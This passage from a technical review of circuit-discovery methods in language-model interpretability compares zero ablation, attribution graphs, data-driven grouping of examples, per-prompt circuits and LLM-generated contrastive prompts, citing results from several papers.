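Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is −0.3. Its score is −2 × −0.3 = 0.6, so removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6 nats, enough to lower a probability of 95% to about 52%. Since a single gradient underestimates some effects in early layers, the researchers average the gradient over ten points between zero and the actual activation. They then add up each feature's scores across token positions, average over the samples in the cluster, and keep the features above a threshold. A similar calculation selects the edges.

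Zero is a more natural replacement value for a feature than for an attention head. A feature is inactive on most text, so setting it to zero gives it the value it normally has when whatever it responds to is absent. A head nearly always outputs something, so the rest of the model may never have run without that output.

The method no longer subtracts whatever two matched prompts have in common. A feature that responds only to "The" would cancel out between "The teacher" and "The teachers", but with zero ablation its full effect counts if it helps the model at all. A circuit for continuing numbered lists can therefore include features that recognise lists, or that make the model expect a number of any kind. The metric has a similar effect because it compares the correct token with the entire vocabulary, which is defensible when nobody has specified a single alternative. But circuits for unrelated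 clusters will probably share many general-purpose features, so an overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that the model uses the same mechanism for both.

Some evidence suggests that zero ablation finds features that matter. In a separate experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Zero ablation gave a circuit of 67 features. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to the profession, many of them gender-related. Removing those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the rate at which its answers matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. However, this experiment used a chosen task with labelled answers, which made it possible to measure the improvement.

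### Clusters 382 and 475

Marks and colleagues annotated two of the cluster circuits in full. Cluster 382 contains number sequences that the model has to continue, such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". Some features in its circuit are narrow induction features that each copy one specific number, such as 3, from earlier in the text. More general features, which increment many different numbers and letters, then turn the 3 into a 4. The filter does not remove these samples, because "Chapter 4" has not appeared before.

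Cluster 475 contains samples in which the next token is "to", followed by a verb. Its circuit begins with features for verbs such as "remember" and "require" and then splits into two branches. One detects words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other detects an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". The branches remain largely separate until the last layer, where both raise the probability of "to".

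Marks and colleagues conclude that each cluster looked like a single mechanism but was a union of several. The evidence for this is better in the "to" cluster, where different sentences seem to need different branches, so a finer clustering might have separated those sentences. In the number cluster, the two kinds of feature work together on the same prediction, so they could equally be called two steps of one mechanism.

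The researchers, not the pipeline, discovered both splits, by reading the features one at a time, which nobody can do for thousands of circuits. A circuit is an average over its cluster, so it can contain two branches without showing which samples use which branch. Two examples also don't show how common such mixtures are. Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of the clusters and circuits "an important open problem". The faithfulness scores they report are for subject-verb agreement, a chosen task with contrastive pairs.

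Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, tried to automate some of this reading. They represent each feature by the internal states on which it is most active, and define the distance between two features as the least movement needed to turn one set of states into the other. For related circuits found with the 2024 pipeline, they group the features within each circuit, then look for features that are repeatedly grouped together. For incrementing sequences, this gave one group that detects opening brackets and another of induction features. The brackets probably reflect how people format lists, the sort of general context that zero ablation allows into circuits.

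To test the grouping, Cao and colleagues had a language model write a caption from half the features in a group, then use the caption to pick out another member from a mixed set. Across 200 circuits of 200 features each, it chose correctly 64% of the time for Google's Gemma-2-2B and 74% for GPT-2. A much simpler distance, which compares only the directions the features write to, scored 62% and 72%. The test measures whether a group has a theme that fits in a caption, but features with a common theme need not do the same job.

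### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the attribution graph, another kind of feature circuit that needs no contrastive pair. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so their features can stand in for the layer's computation. The Anthropic team used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

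Replacing every MLP layer in an 18-layer model this way was only partly successful. On a varied set of prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, the best replacement chose the same next token half the time. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing error back in and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The output then matches exactly, and the direct effects of features on one another become linear. The weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is

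A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection. This is the amount by which the input to t would fall if s were zero, so attribution graphs use the same baseline as the cluster circuits and also pick up general machinery. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has a path for each of the three missing letters. It also has features for being inside an acronym at all, which would largely cancel in a comparison of two acronyms.

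The replacement can match the original model's outputs exactly but compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by perturbing features, and the original model's responses mostly agreed with the graphs. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also leave out why the model moved information from one word to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) begins to explain this.

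Each graph explains one prediction on a prompt that somebody chose, which is the main drawback for finding unknown mechanisms. The connection strengths between features in the replacement model don't depend on any prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues tried reading these directly. Interference between features made the strengths harder to interpret than the graphs, but the team did use them to work out how the model adds small numbers.

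### Combining graphs from many prompts

The remaining option is to make many graphs and combine them. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) released code for making graphs of open-weight models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that a graph with at most 7,500 feature nodes takes from a few seconds to make for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one. Reading a graph takes much longer. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) cites an estimate of two hours per prompt for an experienced researcher, so a thousand prompts would take about a working year.

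Most attempts to speed this up group features that play the same role into "supernodes". *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this across prompts, using individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B as the features. For each neuron on each prompt, it records how much every input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. The similarity score for two neurons on a prompt is the harmonic mean of the cosine similarities between their two kinds of record, with negative values set to zero. This makes the score high only if both records match. For example, cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. *ADAG* averages the scores over all prompts where both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering.

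On questions about state capitals, with 64 clusters, the method had a silhouette score of 0.19, compared with 0.02 for plain k-means. This score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer members are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. A score of 0.19 is still low, so the clusters overlap a good deal. In 10% of the pairs that k-means put together, the two neurons had opposite effects on every output, which almost never happened with the new method. The similarity measure also gives a score of zero to two neurons that never appear on the same prompt. A neuron for Texas and one for California may do the same job in different questions, but the averaged similarity does not show this directly.

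Birardi and Paulo tested whether each group of features has the effect its label implies. They grouped the features in Gemma-2-2B's graphs by how they respond to a few extra prompts about the same concepts. They then suppressed the groups for one American state and amplified those for another, to see whether the model would name the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. In a smaller comparison with Dallas as the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and a human's grouping of the target features succeeded for 38. Amplifying the most influential features regardless of their labels worked for at most 6. These figures count the best of several combinations of groups and strengths, though the random features had the same advantage. On other subjects, the success rate was 77.8% for book authors,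 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters.

This is stronger evidence than a silhouette score, because it shows that the groups control the answer. However, both methods start from prompts that people wrote around a known question, so they automate the interpretation of a task's circuit, but people still have to choose the task.

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) still chooses the prompts but not the outputs, sampling 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. It then clusters the answers by meaning and by the transcoder features that contributed to them. Answers that clustered tightly by meaning were often spread out by mechanism, and vice versa. The combined method had lower overall error than k-means on meaning or mechanism alone in 94% of settings, which is unsurprising because it was the only one of the three that directly minimised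 that error.

Cho and colleagues group samples, as do Rai and colleagues, who use edge attributions. Grouping samples shows where a model might be using different mechanisms, while grouping features helps explain what each mechanism consists of. A search through broad text would need both. Among the graph-based projects, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) comes closest to such a search. In its proof of concept, language models label graphs automatically so that an open-ended search can pick out interesting ones. Its main test covers 15 reference graphs from one model, and its feature grouping ignores each feature's layer, the token it responds to and how features influence one another.

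## Grouping examples by attribution before finding circuits

The circuit for "to" had two branches because it was averaged over sentences that needed different branches. The same could happen to any circuit found by averaging attribution scores over many examples, including the circuits for chosen tasks. Rai and colleagues tested how easily this happens and proposed a remedy called Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD). It groups examples by how the model processes them, then finds a separate circuit for each group. DCD works on datasets that researchers built for known tasks, so it is less ambitious than a search through raw text, but researchers can check the groups against the known tasks.

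### One circuit for two tasks

The experiments used four tasks: the indirect-object task, entity binding, arithmetic and sequence completion. In entity binding, the prompt lists the contents of several boxes, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name what is in one of them. In arithmetic it has to complete sums such as "10 + 50 =", and in sequence completion it has to continue repeated lists of names.

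For each pair of tasks, Rai and colleagues looked for a circuit on 600 examples of one task, then on 600 of the other, then on 600 drawn half from each. They scored edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 5%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has roughly a million edges, that is around 50,000. The circuits for arithmetic and entity binding in this model had the following faithfulness on new examples:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
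|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, so the model presumably handles the two tasks differently. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone, so a researcher who thought of the mixed dataset as one task would see no sign of a problem in the scores.

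Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit therefore consists almost entirely of edges from the other two, and there is no sign of a third mechanism that handles both tasks.

Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose an edge scores 0.8 on every arithmetic example and 0 on every entity-binding example. Its average over the mixture is 0.4. Edges that matter only for entity binding also lose half their score, so the ranking within each task stays the same, and the circuit can include the top edges for both tasks if it is large enough. It seems to have had plenty of room. All three circuits have the same number of edges, and the mixed one contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful on arithmetic. With a much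 smaller limit, the edges needed for both tasks might not have fit.

With EAP-IG, the mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair. A cruder version that uses a single gradient gave the same pattern in seven of nine combinations. One exception was arithmetic and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had in effect captured only one task. In GPT-2, Rai and colleagues also measured each edge's effect by ablating it directly instead of estimating the effect from gradients. The mixed circuit scored 0.84 on indirect objects and 0.46 on sequence completion, while the single-task circuits scored −0.15 and 0.14 on each other's task, so the pattern is not caused by the gradient estimates. Rai and colleagues claim only that a circuit can mix two mechanisms without its faithfulness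 showing it, and their results support this well.

### Several circuits for one task

Few researchers would accidentally mix arithmetic prompts with prompts about boxes, so Rai and colleagues tested whether ordinary tasks are mixtures too. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the difficulty, wording or subject matter but keeping the rule for the right answer. For example, some indirect-object prompts have three people instead of two, and others use "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. Some entity-binding variants list eight boxes and differ only in which box the question is about.

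They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in one respect. A circuit transfers from variant A to variant B if it does about as well on B as B's own circuit, within a margin that accounts for the choice of test prompts. To set each variant's margin, they drew two random resamples of its test prompts, compared the same circuit's faithfulness on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The margin is the difference that 95% of these comparisons stayed below. For each pair of variants, they used the larger of the two margins. The median margin was 5.6 percentage points.

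The circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so these totals mostly describe that task. The sequence-completion circuits transferred in both directions in all nine of their pairs, which fits the idea that induction heads perform the same function whatever the tokens are.

One-way transfer is the most common result and the hardest to interpret. In Llama, the circuit for three people scores 0.98 on two-person prompts, higher than the two-person circuit's 0.90. But the two-person circuit scores only 0.57 on three-person prompts, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit. The mechanism for three people may contain the one for two people and add something to it, or the model may have two distinct mechanisms that overlap, and the three-person circuit happens to include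 enough of both.

Rai and colleagues give both of these explanations. A simpler possibility is that the search found a better circuit for one variant than for the other. On two-box test prompts, Llama's circuit for two boxes scores only 0.65, while its circuit for eight boxes scores 0.87. A circuit that misses part of the model's mechanism for one variant could fail on another even if the model handles both in the same way.

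The margin covers only the choice of test prompts, but the choice of prompts for finding the circuit matters too. Rai and colleagues compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data had a similarity of only 0.58, compared with 0.026 for random sets of edges. The median similarity was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction. By this measure, one-way pairs are no less similar than two-way pairs, and both are nearly as similar as circuits from two halves of one dataset.

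The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms. Three of them compare names with letters in the indirect-object task, one in each model. But even these failures were partial, since the transferred circuits scored between 0.39 and 0.96, far above the −0.17 and 0.12 for unrelated tasks. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the eighth box scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth. The fourth box's own circuit scored 0.98 on them, so the shortfall only just exceeds the margin.

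The circuits also change gradually from one box position to the next. In Qwen, circuits for neighbouring positions have a similarity of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth have a similarity of 0.41. This makes it hard to say where one mechanism ends and another begins. So the variants show that a model doesn't use exactly the same components for every example of a task, but they are much weaker evidence that it has several unrelated ways of doing the task.

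### How the grouping works

DCD leaves open how to sort the examples. The version that Rai and colleagues tested has five steps:

1. Compute the EAP-IG score of every edge on each example separately, using that example's own altered prompt. This gives one list of scores per example.
2. In each list, find the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score. Set these edges to 1 and all others to 0.
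3. Shorten each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most.
4. Sort the shortened lists into groups with k-means.
5. Run the ordinary circuit search on each group.

For the second step, an example might have five edges that score 60, −30, 9.5, 0.3 and −0.2. The absolute scores add up to 100. The first two edges account for 90% of this total and the first three account for 99.5%, so the list becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

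This stops a few very strong edges from dominating the comparison, but it also discards the sizes and signs of the scores. The edge with a score of 60 counts no more than the one with 9.5, and an edge that supports the right answer on one example and opposes it on another looks the same in both lists. Rai and colleagues report similar results without this step, which suggests that the lost information made little difference on their tasks.

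For mixtures of tasks, the gap statistic determined the number of groups. It compares how tightly k-means groups the real lists with how tightly it groups random points spread over the same range. The rule picks the smallest number of groups at which adding one more does not clearly increase the difference between the two.

### What the groups recover

To see what the grouping adds, Rai and colleagues also divided the same examples at random into groups of the same sizes and found a circuit for each group. Without this baseline, one could easily mistake differences caused only by splitting the data for meaningful ones.

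On mixtures of tasks, the method divided about 1,000 examples into 7 groups for GPT-2, 7 for Qwen and 11 for Llama, and every group contained examples of only one task. The circuits from these groups mostly worked on their own task and failed on the others, while GPT-2's circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both of its tasks. However, random groups are a weak comparison here, because the tasks have so little wording in common that grouping examples by their words alone would probably separate them too.

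The variants of a single task are a harder test. In the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, the method put the two variants in different groups. All the indirect-object examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples ended up in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. But the circuits from these groups showed a clear two-block pattern, with different circuits working on different variants, in only four of the seven pairs. A fifth pair showed a weaker version of the pattern, and random groups showed a boundary in two pairs. The method's advantage is therefore small even where it should be largest, and it had no consistent advantage in the other 129 pairs.

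Separate groups may also share a mechanism. In Llama, 199 of the 200 examples with the shortest repeating pattern formed their own group, although the sequence-completion circuits all transferred to one another.

Some groups may instead reflect how the researchers wrote the altered prompts. For most indirect-object variants, the altered prompt replaces one name, but for prompts with three people it replaces two. Three-person prompts formed their own group in all three models. The models could be processing these prompts differently, but replacing two names rather than one would also change the attribution scores.

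Much of the procedure is still manual. People chose the tasks, generated the prompts from templates, and supplied an altered prompt and a counterfactual answer for every example. When grouping examples within a task, they set the number of groups to the known number of variants, because the gap statistic typically gave ten groups when there were only two or three. On text where nobody knows the right number, the method would probably split single mechanisms into many groups.

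### One circuit for every prompt

A more radical way to avoid averaging is to find a circuit for each prompt first and compare the circuits afterwards. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* with a method called ACC++, which traces why each attention head attended to the tokens it did. The method needs one run of the model and no altered prompt.

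Before a head divides its attention, it gives every earlier token s a score from the current token d:

score = x_d · Ω · x_s = Σ_k (x_d · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual stream at the two tokens, and Ω is a fixed matrix of the head's weights. The second form breaks Ω into pairs of directions u_k and v_k, and each pair has a strength σ_k. Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the score is a sum of contributions, one for each earlier component and direction. Franco and colleagues call these contributions signals.

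ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention from d to s, then removes them one by one, starting with the largest, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards, repeating the procedure for each head it reaches.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for indirect-object prompts, then clustered the circuits by Jaccard similarity. The prompts had 15 wordings, and the indirect object was either the first or the second name. In GPT-2, the circuits split into two clusters by whether the indirect object came first, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, which followed the wording. Rai and colleagues' quite different method also separated GPT-2's prompts roughly by name order, but not those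 of Qwen or Llama. There seems to be no general rule about which changes to a prompt matter.

The two GPT-2 clusters share many signals, but they differ in an important way in the signals that reach head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the passages where it was strongest. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head responds to it. When the indirect object comes first, that label would fit the wrong name, and the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure.

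This is more specific than a difference in faithfulness, but the labels are only suggestive. A second test checked whether each label matched its signal's strongest passages more often than random passages. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 31% of those in Gemma-2-2B passed.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) takes the opposite view, that circuits are stable structures in the weights rather than something the model constructs anew for each input. The two views are closer than they sound, because the same head copies the name in both of GPT-2's clusters, and only the information that determines which name it copies differs. Similarly, Franco and colleagues found that mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but its circuits clustered first by name order and then by language.

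ACC++ doesn't need altered prompts, so it might be easier to use on broad text than DCD. It does need an answer to trace back from, but on ordinary text that could be the actual next token. More seriously, it stops at MLP layers, so it can show that an MLP layer produced a signal but not what caused the layer to produce it.

### Why the choice of parts matters

How similar two examples look also depends on which parts of the model a method compares. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this on six tasks and five models, with 1,000 examples per task. They defined each example's circuit as the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores, and counted a part as shared if it appeared in at least half of the task's circuits.

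Shared parts made up a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons. The share was only slightly higher for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B than for neurons.

Heads and layers looked consistent largely because the model needs many of them for every task. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and layers reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, 14 of them MLP layers.

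Neither choice is ideal for grouping examples. Examples of unrelated tasks may look alike when compared by heads and layers, while two examples of the same task may share almost no neurons. The low figure for neurons doesn't necessarily mean that each example has its own mechanism. Adding 12 and 30 may need different neurons from adding 45 and 7, even if the procedure is the same. The quanta method had a similar problem with induction, where one mechanism handles different content.

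Rai and colleagues used edges between heads and layers, which give a more detailed comparison than the heads and layers themselves, and these edges did separate the tasks. But the attribution method may influence the groups as much as the model does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution from one layer to the next. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and layers had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks were more alike, at 0.56. Repeating a grouping with a second attribution method would show whether the same examples stay together.

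### Grouping a model's own answers

Cho and colleagues also sample the answers from the model. They group these answers by both meaning and mechanism, which requires a rule for how much weight to give each and how many groups to form.

Each answer gets two lists of numbers. One comes from a separate model that represents the meaning of texts. The other contains an attribution score for every transcoder feature that was active on the question, averaged over the words of the answer. Answers that the model considers more probable also get more weight. The method then looks for the grouping with the lowest value of

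L = H + β · (γ · D_meaning + (1 − γ) · D_mechanism)

H is the entropy of the group sizes, −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is group k's share of the total weight. It is 0 for a single group. The two distortions, written D, measure how far answers lie from the centre of their group in meaning and in mechanism. Spreading the answers over more groups reduces the distortions but increases H. This trade-off comes from rate–distortion theory, which studies how much detail a compressed message has to lose. A larger β gives the distortions more weight and so produces more groups, while γ sets the balance between meaning and mechanism.

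The method starts with all answers in one group and splits a group whenever this reduces the weighted distortion by more than it increases the entropy. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.5, and splitting the only group in half would reduce D_meaning by 0.2 and D_mechanism by 1.6. The weighted distortion would fall by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.9, while the entropy would rise from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69, so the method would split the group. It also merges a group into the others if this would lower L.

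Mechanism counts for far more than the formula suggests, because the two distortions have very different scales. With β and γ both at 0.5, the average D_meaning was 0.23 and the average D_mechanism was 13.56, so meaning contributed less than 2% of the combined distortion. The groups are also tighter than those from k-means, but this has little to do with combining meaning and mechanism. At a similar entropy, k-means on the attribution scores alone had a mechanism distortion of 40.62, three times as high, even though it grouped only by mechanism. This is probably because k-means minimises squared distances, whereas D_mechanism uses absolute ones.

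One of the questions was "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'". Qwen3-8B invented many different singers, but the first three groups did not separate them by name. One group contained solo artists with the song title in a particular format, another contained bands with further details, and the third contained plainly formatted answers. A larger β gave five groups, with the bands split by whether the answer listed their members or described their genre, and the next step gave nine. Most groups at the same level shared fewer than half of their 100 strongest features, but the overlap between a group and the smaller groups split from it was above 0.6. The groups therefore seem to form a real hierarchy, based more on the style of the answers than on knowledge.

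Cho and colleagues then tested whether the features influence the answers. They took the most central answer in each group, found the five or ten features with the largest attribution scores, and varied the strength of those features between zero and double. If they do influence the answers, strengthening the features that support the central answer should make the whole group's answers more likely. The correlation between feature strength and the change in the answers' logits was between 0.20 and 0.39, depending on the settings. Features from a random answer in the same group gave correlations of 0.10 to 0.23, and features from groups based only on meaning gave correlations close to zero. Grouping by attribution therefore captures some causal information that grouping by meaning misses, but the effect is modest.

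This approach doesn't need altered prompts or a chosen answer, so it depends less on the researcher than DCD does. But each question gets its own set of groups, so finding a mechanism that the model uses throughout ordinary text would require matching groups across thousands of questions. The experiments on single questions don't show whether that is possible.

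## Letting a language model write the contrastive prompts

Rai and colleagues wrote a rule for each task by hand, which gave them an altered prompt for every example. Text from an unsupervised cluster doesn't come with altered prompts. Marks and colleagues used zero ablation instead, which let general-purpose components into the circuit. A possible compromise is to have a language model write the missing prompts. Several systems automate part of this work, but in most of them the language model writes something other than contrastive pairs, or the result isn't a circuit.

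### What makes a pair usable

The two prompts in a usable pair differ in one fact, and changing that fact has to change the right answer. They also need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions, and the model being studied has to answer both correctly.

The first requirement follows from the attribution score, (z′ − z) · ∇L, which can be high for an edge that carries anything that differs between the prompts. Researchers don't always agree on how much should differ. For the indirect-object task, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) changes only the repeated name. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) changes all the names, so Mary and John become Dan and David, and the person giving the drink becomes Sarah. An edge that only carries the name "Mary" largely cancels out in the first version but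 can score highly in the second.

Positions matter because the method subtracts activations token by token. One extra token near the start of the altered prompt would shift everything after it, so each later subtraction would compare activations from two different words. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by generating pairs with a program and discarding any whose two prompts differ in structure. A pair that lines up for one model may not work for another, since models split text into tokens differently. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues used only GPT-2 small for their task about years because Llama-3-8B's tokeniser did not suit the task.

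The model must also get both prompts right, because otherwise the difference between its two runs may reflect its error rather than the changed fact. This requirement is harder to apply. Researchers can check both answers for pairs of sums or number sequences, but if a third name replaces the repeated one in an indirect-object prompt, the altered prompt has no single right answer, so they can check only the original.

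Some behaviours don't fit the contrastive-pair format. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for circuit discovery, builds pairs by filling an original template and an altered one from a dataset's columns. It includes an instruction-following test only for evaluation, because instruction-following "has no natural contrastive pair".

### Three pairs for a cluster of numbers

A pipeline that starts from a description instead of a template could work like this:

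1. A person or a language model describes a behaviour, or what the samples in a cluster have in common.
2. A language model writes pairs to fit the description and gives the right answer to each prompt.
3. A program discards pairs with mismatched positions or identical answers, and pairs that the target model gets wrong.
4. An ordinary search finds a circuit from the remaining pairs.
5. If few pairs survive or the circuit performs badly, the language model revises the description or the pairs.

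Take the cluster of incremented numbers, with the description "continues a numbered sequence by adding one". The original prompt is "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3, Chapter", and the answer is 4. A language model might propose three altered prompts:

| Altered prompt | Answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 5, Chapter 6, Chapter 7, Chapter | 8 | The position in the sequence |
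| Chapter 3, Chapter 3, Chapter 3, Chapter | 3 | Whether the number goes up |
| Section 1, Section 2, Section 3, Section | 4 | The word before the number |

The "Section" pair is faulty, although it looks the neatest. The answer is 4 for both prompts, so there is no second answer to use in a logit difference. Edges that carry the numbers also cancel out, so the circuit would mostly show how the model tells chapters from sections. The prompts probably line up, and a model that can count will get both right, so a filter for accuracy alone would keep the pair.

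The other two pairs are both valid, but they give high scores to different edges. Suppose one edge carries the last number in the sequence and another carries a signal to count upwards. Their outputs on the original prompt are 2.0 and 1.5, and the gradient of the loss is −0.4 for both. Changing the sequence to 5, 6, 7 lowers the first output to 0.5 and leaves the second the same, so the scores are (0.5 − 2.0) × −0.4 = 0.6 and 0. When the sequence is 3, 3, 3, the last number is unchanged but the counting signal falls to 0, so the scores are 0 and (0 − 1.5) × −0.4 = 0.6.

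If a language model wrote only pairs of the first kind, the resulting circuit could therefore lack the step that adds one. Every pair would pass the filter, and the circuit could still score well on similar pairs, because ablating with an altered prompt that also counts upwards leaves the counting signal intact. A better test would run the circuit on the cluster's own samples, with everything else in the model set to zero or an average. If the circuit can't recover the model's predictions, the pairs may have missed part of the mechanism. But this test is strict, because a circuit can also fail it by lacking general machinery that the pairs were meant to cancel.

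### Generated schemas

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues provide an early example of using a language model inside circuit discovery. The language model writes a schema, which divides the prompts in an existing dataset into labelled spans of tokens. People still supply the task, the examples and the altered prompts.

The schema is for finding circuits that distinguish between token positions. Most automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all positions, so an edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another appears not to matter. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, preventing this cancellation changed 17% of the top 1% of edges, while using a different subset of the data changed 4%. But when examples vary in length, their positions may not correspond, because the fifth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in the next. A schema solves this by labeling "war" in one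 prompt and "Black Plague" in another as "Subject" and treating each as a single position.

The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drafts three schemas from different samples of the data and merges them. The pipeline accepts the merged schema if it fits at least 80% of the sampled examples. Claude then assigns the tokens of every example in the dataset to spans, and the run succeeds if at least 90% of examples have all their spans in the right order and every token in exactly one span. One of the first three runs usually succeeded. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not meet the threshold.

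The researchers also tried telling the language model which tokens most influenced the target model. They multiplied each token's embedding by the gradient, converted the sizes of the results into shares of the total, and marked every token whose share was above average. In prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the language model had originally put all four digits of the first year in one span, but with the marks it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human schema did. Across three tasks, schemas written with the marks led to circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas, and slightly more faithful for indirect objects in Llama-3-8B.

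This makes circuit discovery less dependent on rigid templates, which would help with natural text. However, every example must contain the same spans in the same order, and samples from a cluster of web text rarely will. For a pipeline that writes pairs, the more useful result is probably that the marks help, because it shows that a language model does better with evidence from the target model than with the text alone.

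### One circuit per question

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. They aim to explain responses to whatever users ask, though their experiments use questions with known answers. For multiple-choice questions, they keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

The replacement works for any multiple-choice question and needs no language model to write it, but it removes the whole question rather than one fact, so the circuit covers everything that connects the question to the options. Mueller and colleagues instead changed the option labels from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez point out that this mostly picks out edges for matching labels.

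The replacement also doesn't guarantee a worse answer. On one marketing question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave the correct option a probability 0.17 higher than the average of the others. Without the question, this lead rose to 0.39. A circuit with a lead of 0.09 then had an ordinary faithfulness score of 1.32, although it did worse than the full model. Wu and Barez therefore use a different measure:

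NDF = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(G′)|, 1)

Here m(G′) is the full model's result on the altered question, and the other terms are defined as in the ordinary score. The measure always lies between 0 and 1. This circuit scored 0.68, which is easier to interpret than 1.32, but the prompt pair is still flawed.

In Wu and Barez's experiments, GPT-4o rewords each question nine times, producing paraphrases rather than contrastive prompts. They find one circuit from the original question and one from each paraphrase, then keep the circuit that performs best on the original. On nine sets of exam questions, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits found from the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same score.

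Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same question used to score them inflates the result. The effect seems limited, because on astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits were ten times as large. Adding random noise to the edge scores also produced some small, faithful circuits, but fewer than the paraphrases did. So some of the benefit may come from having several circuits to choose from, regardless of how the prompts are worded.

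### Agents that design their own prompts

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and using the results to decide what to do next. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one from Claude Opus 4.1 that designs its own prompt pairs for activation patching. The agent starts with a known circuit, the circuit's task and 20 prompts, and has to explain what each component does. In one indirect-object experiment, it replaced the people in the prompts with a company and a client to see whether an attention head responded to grammatical roles or only to names.

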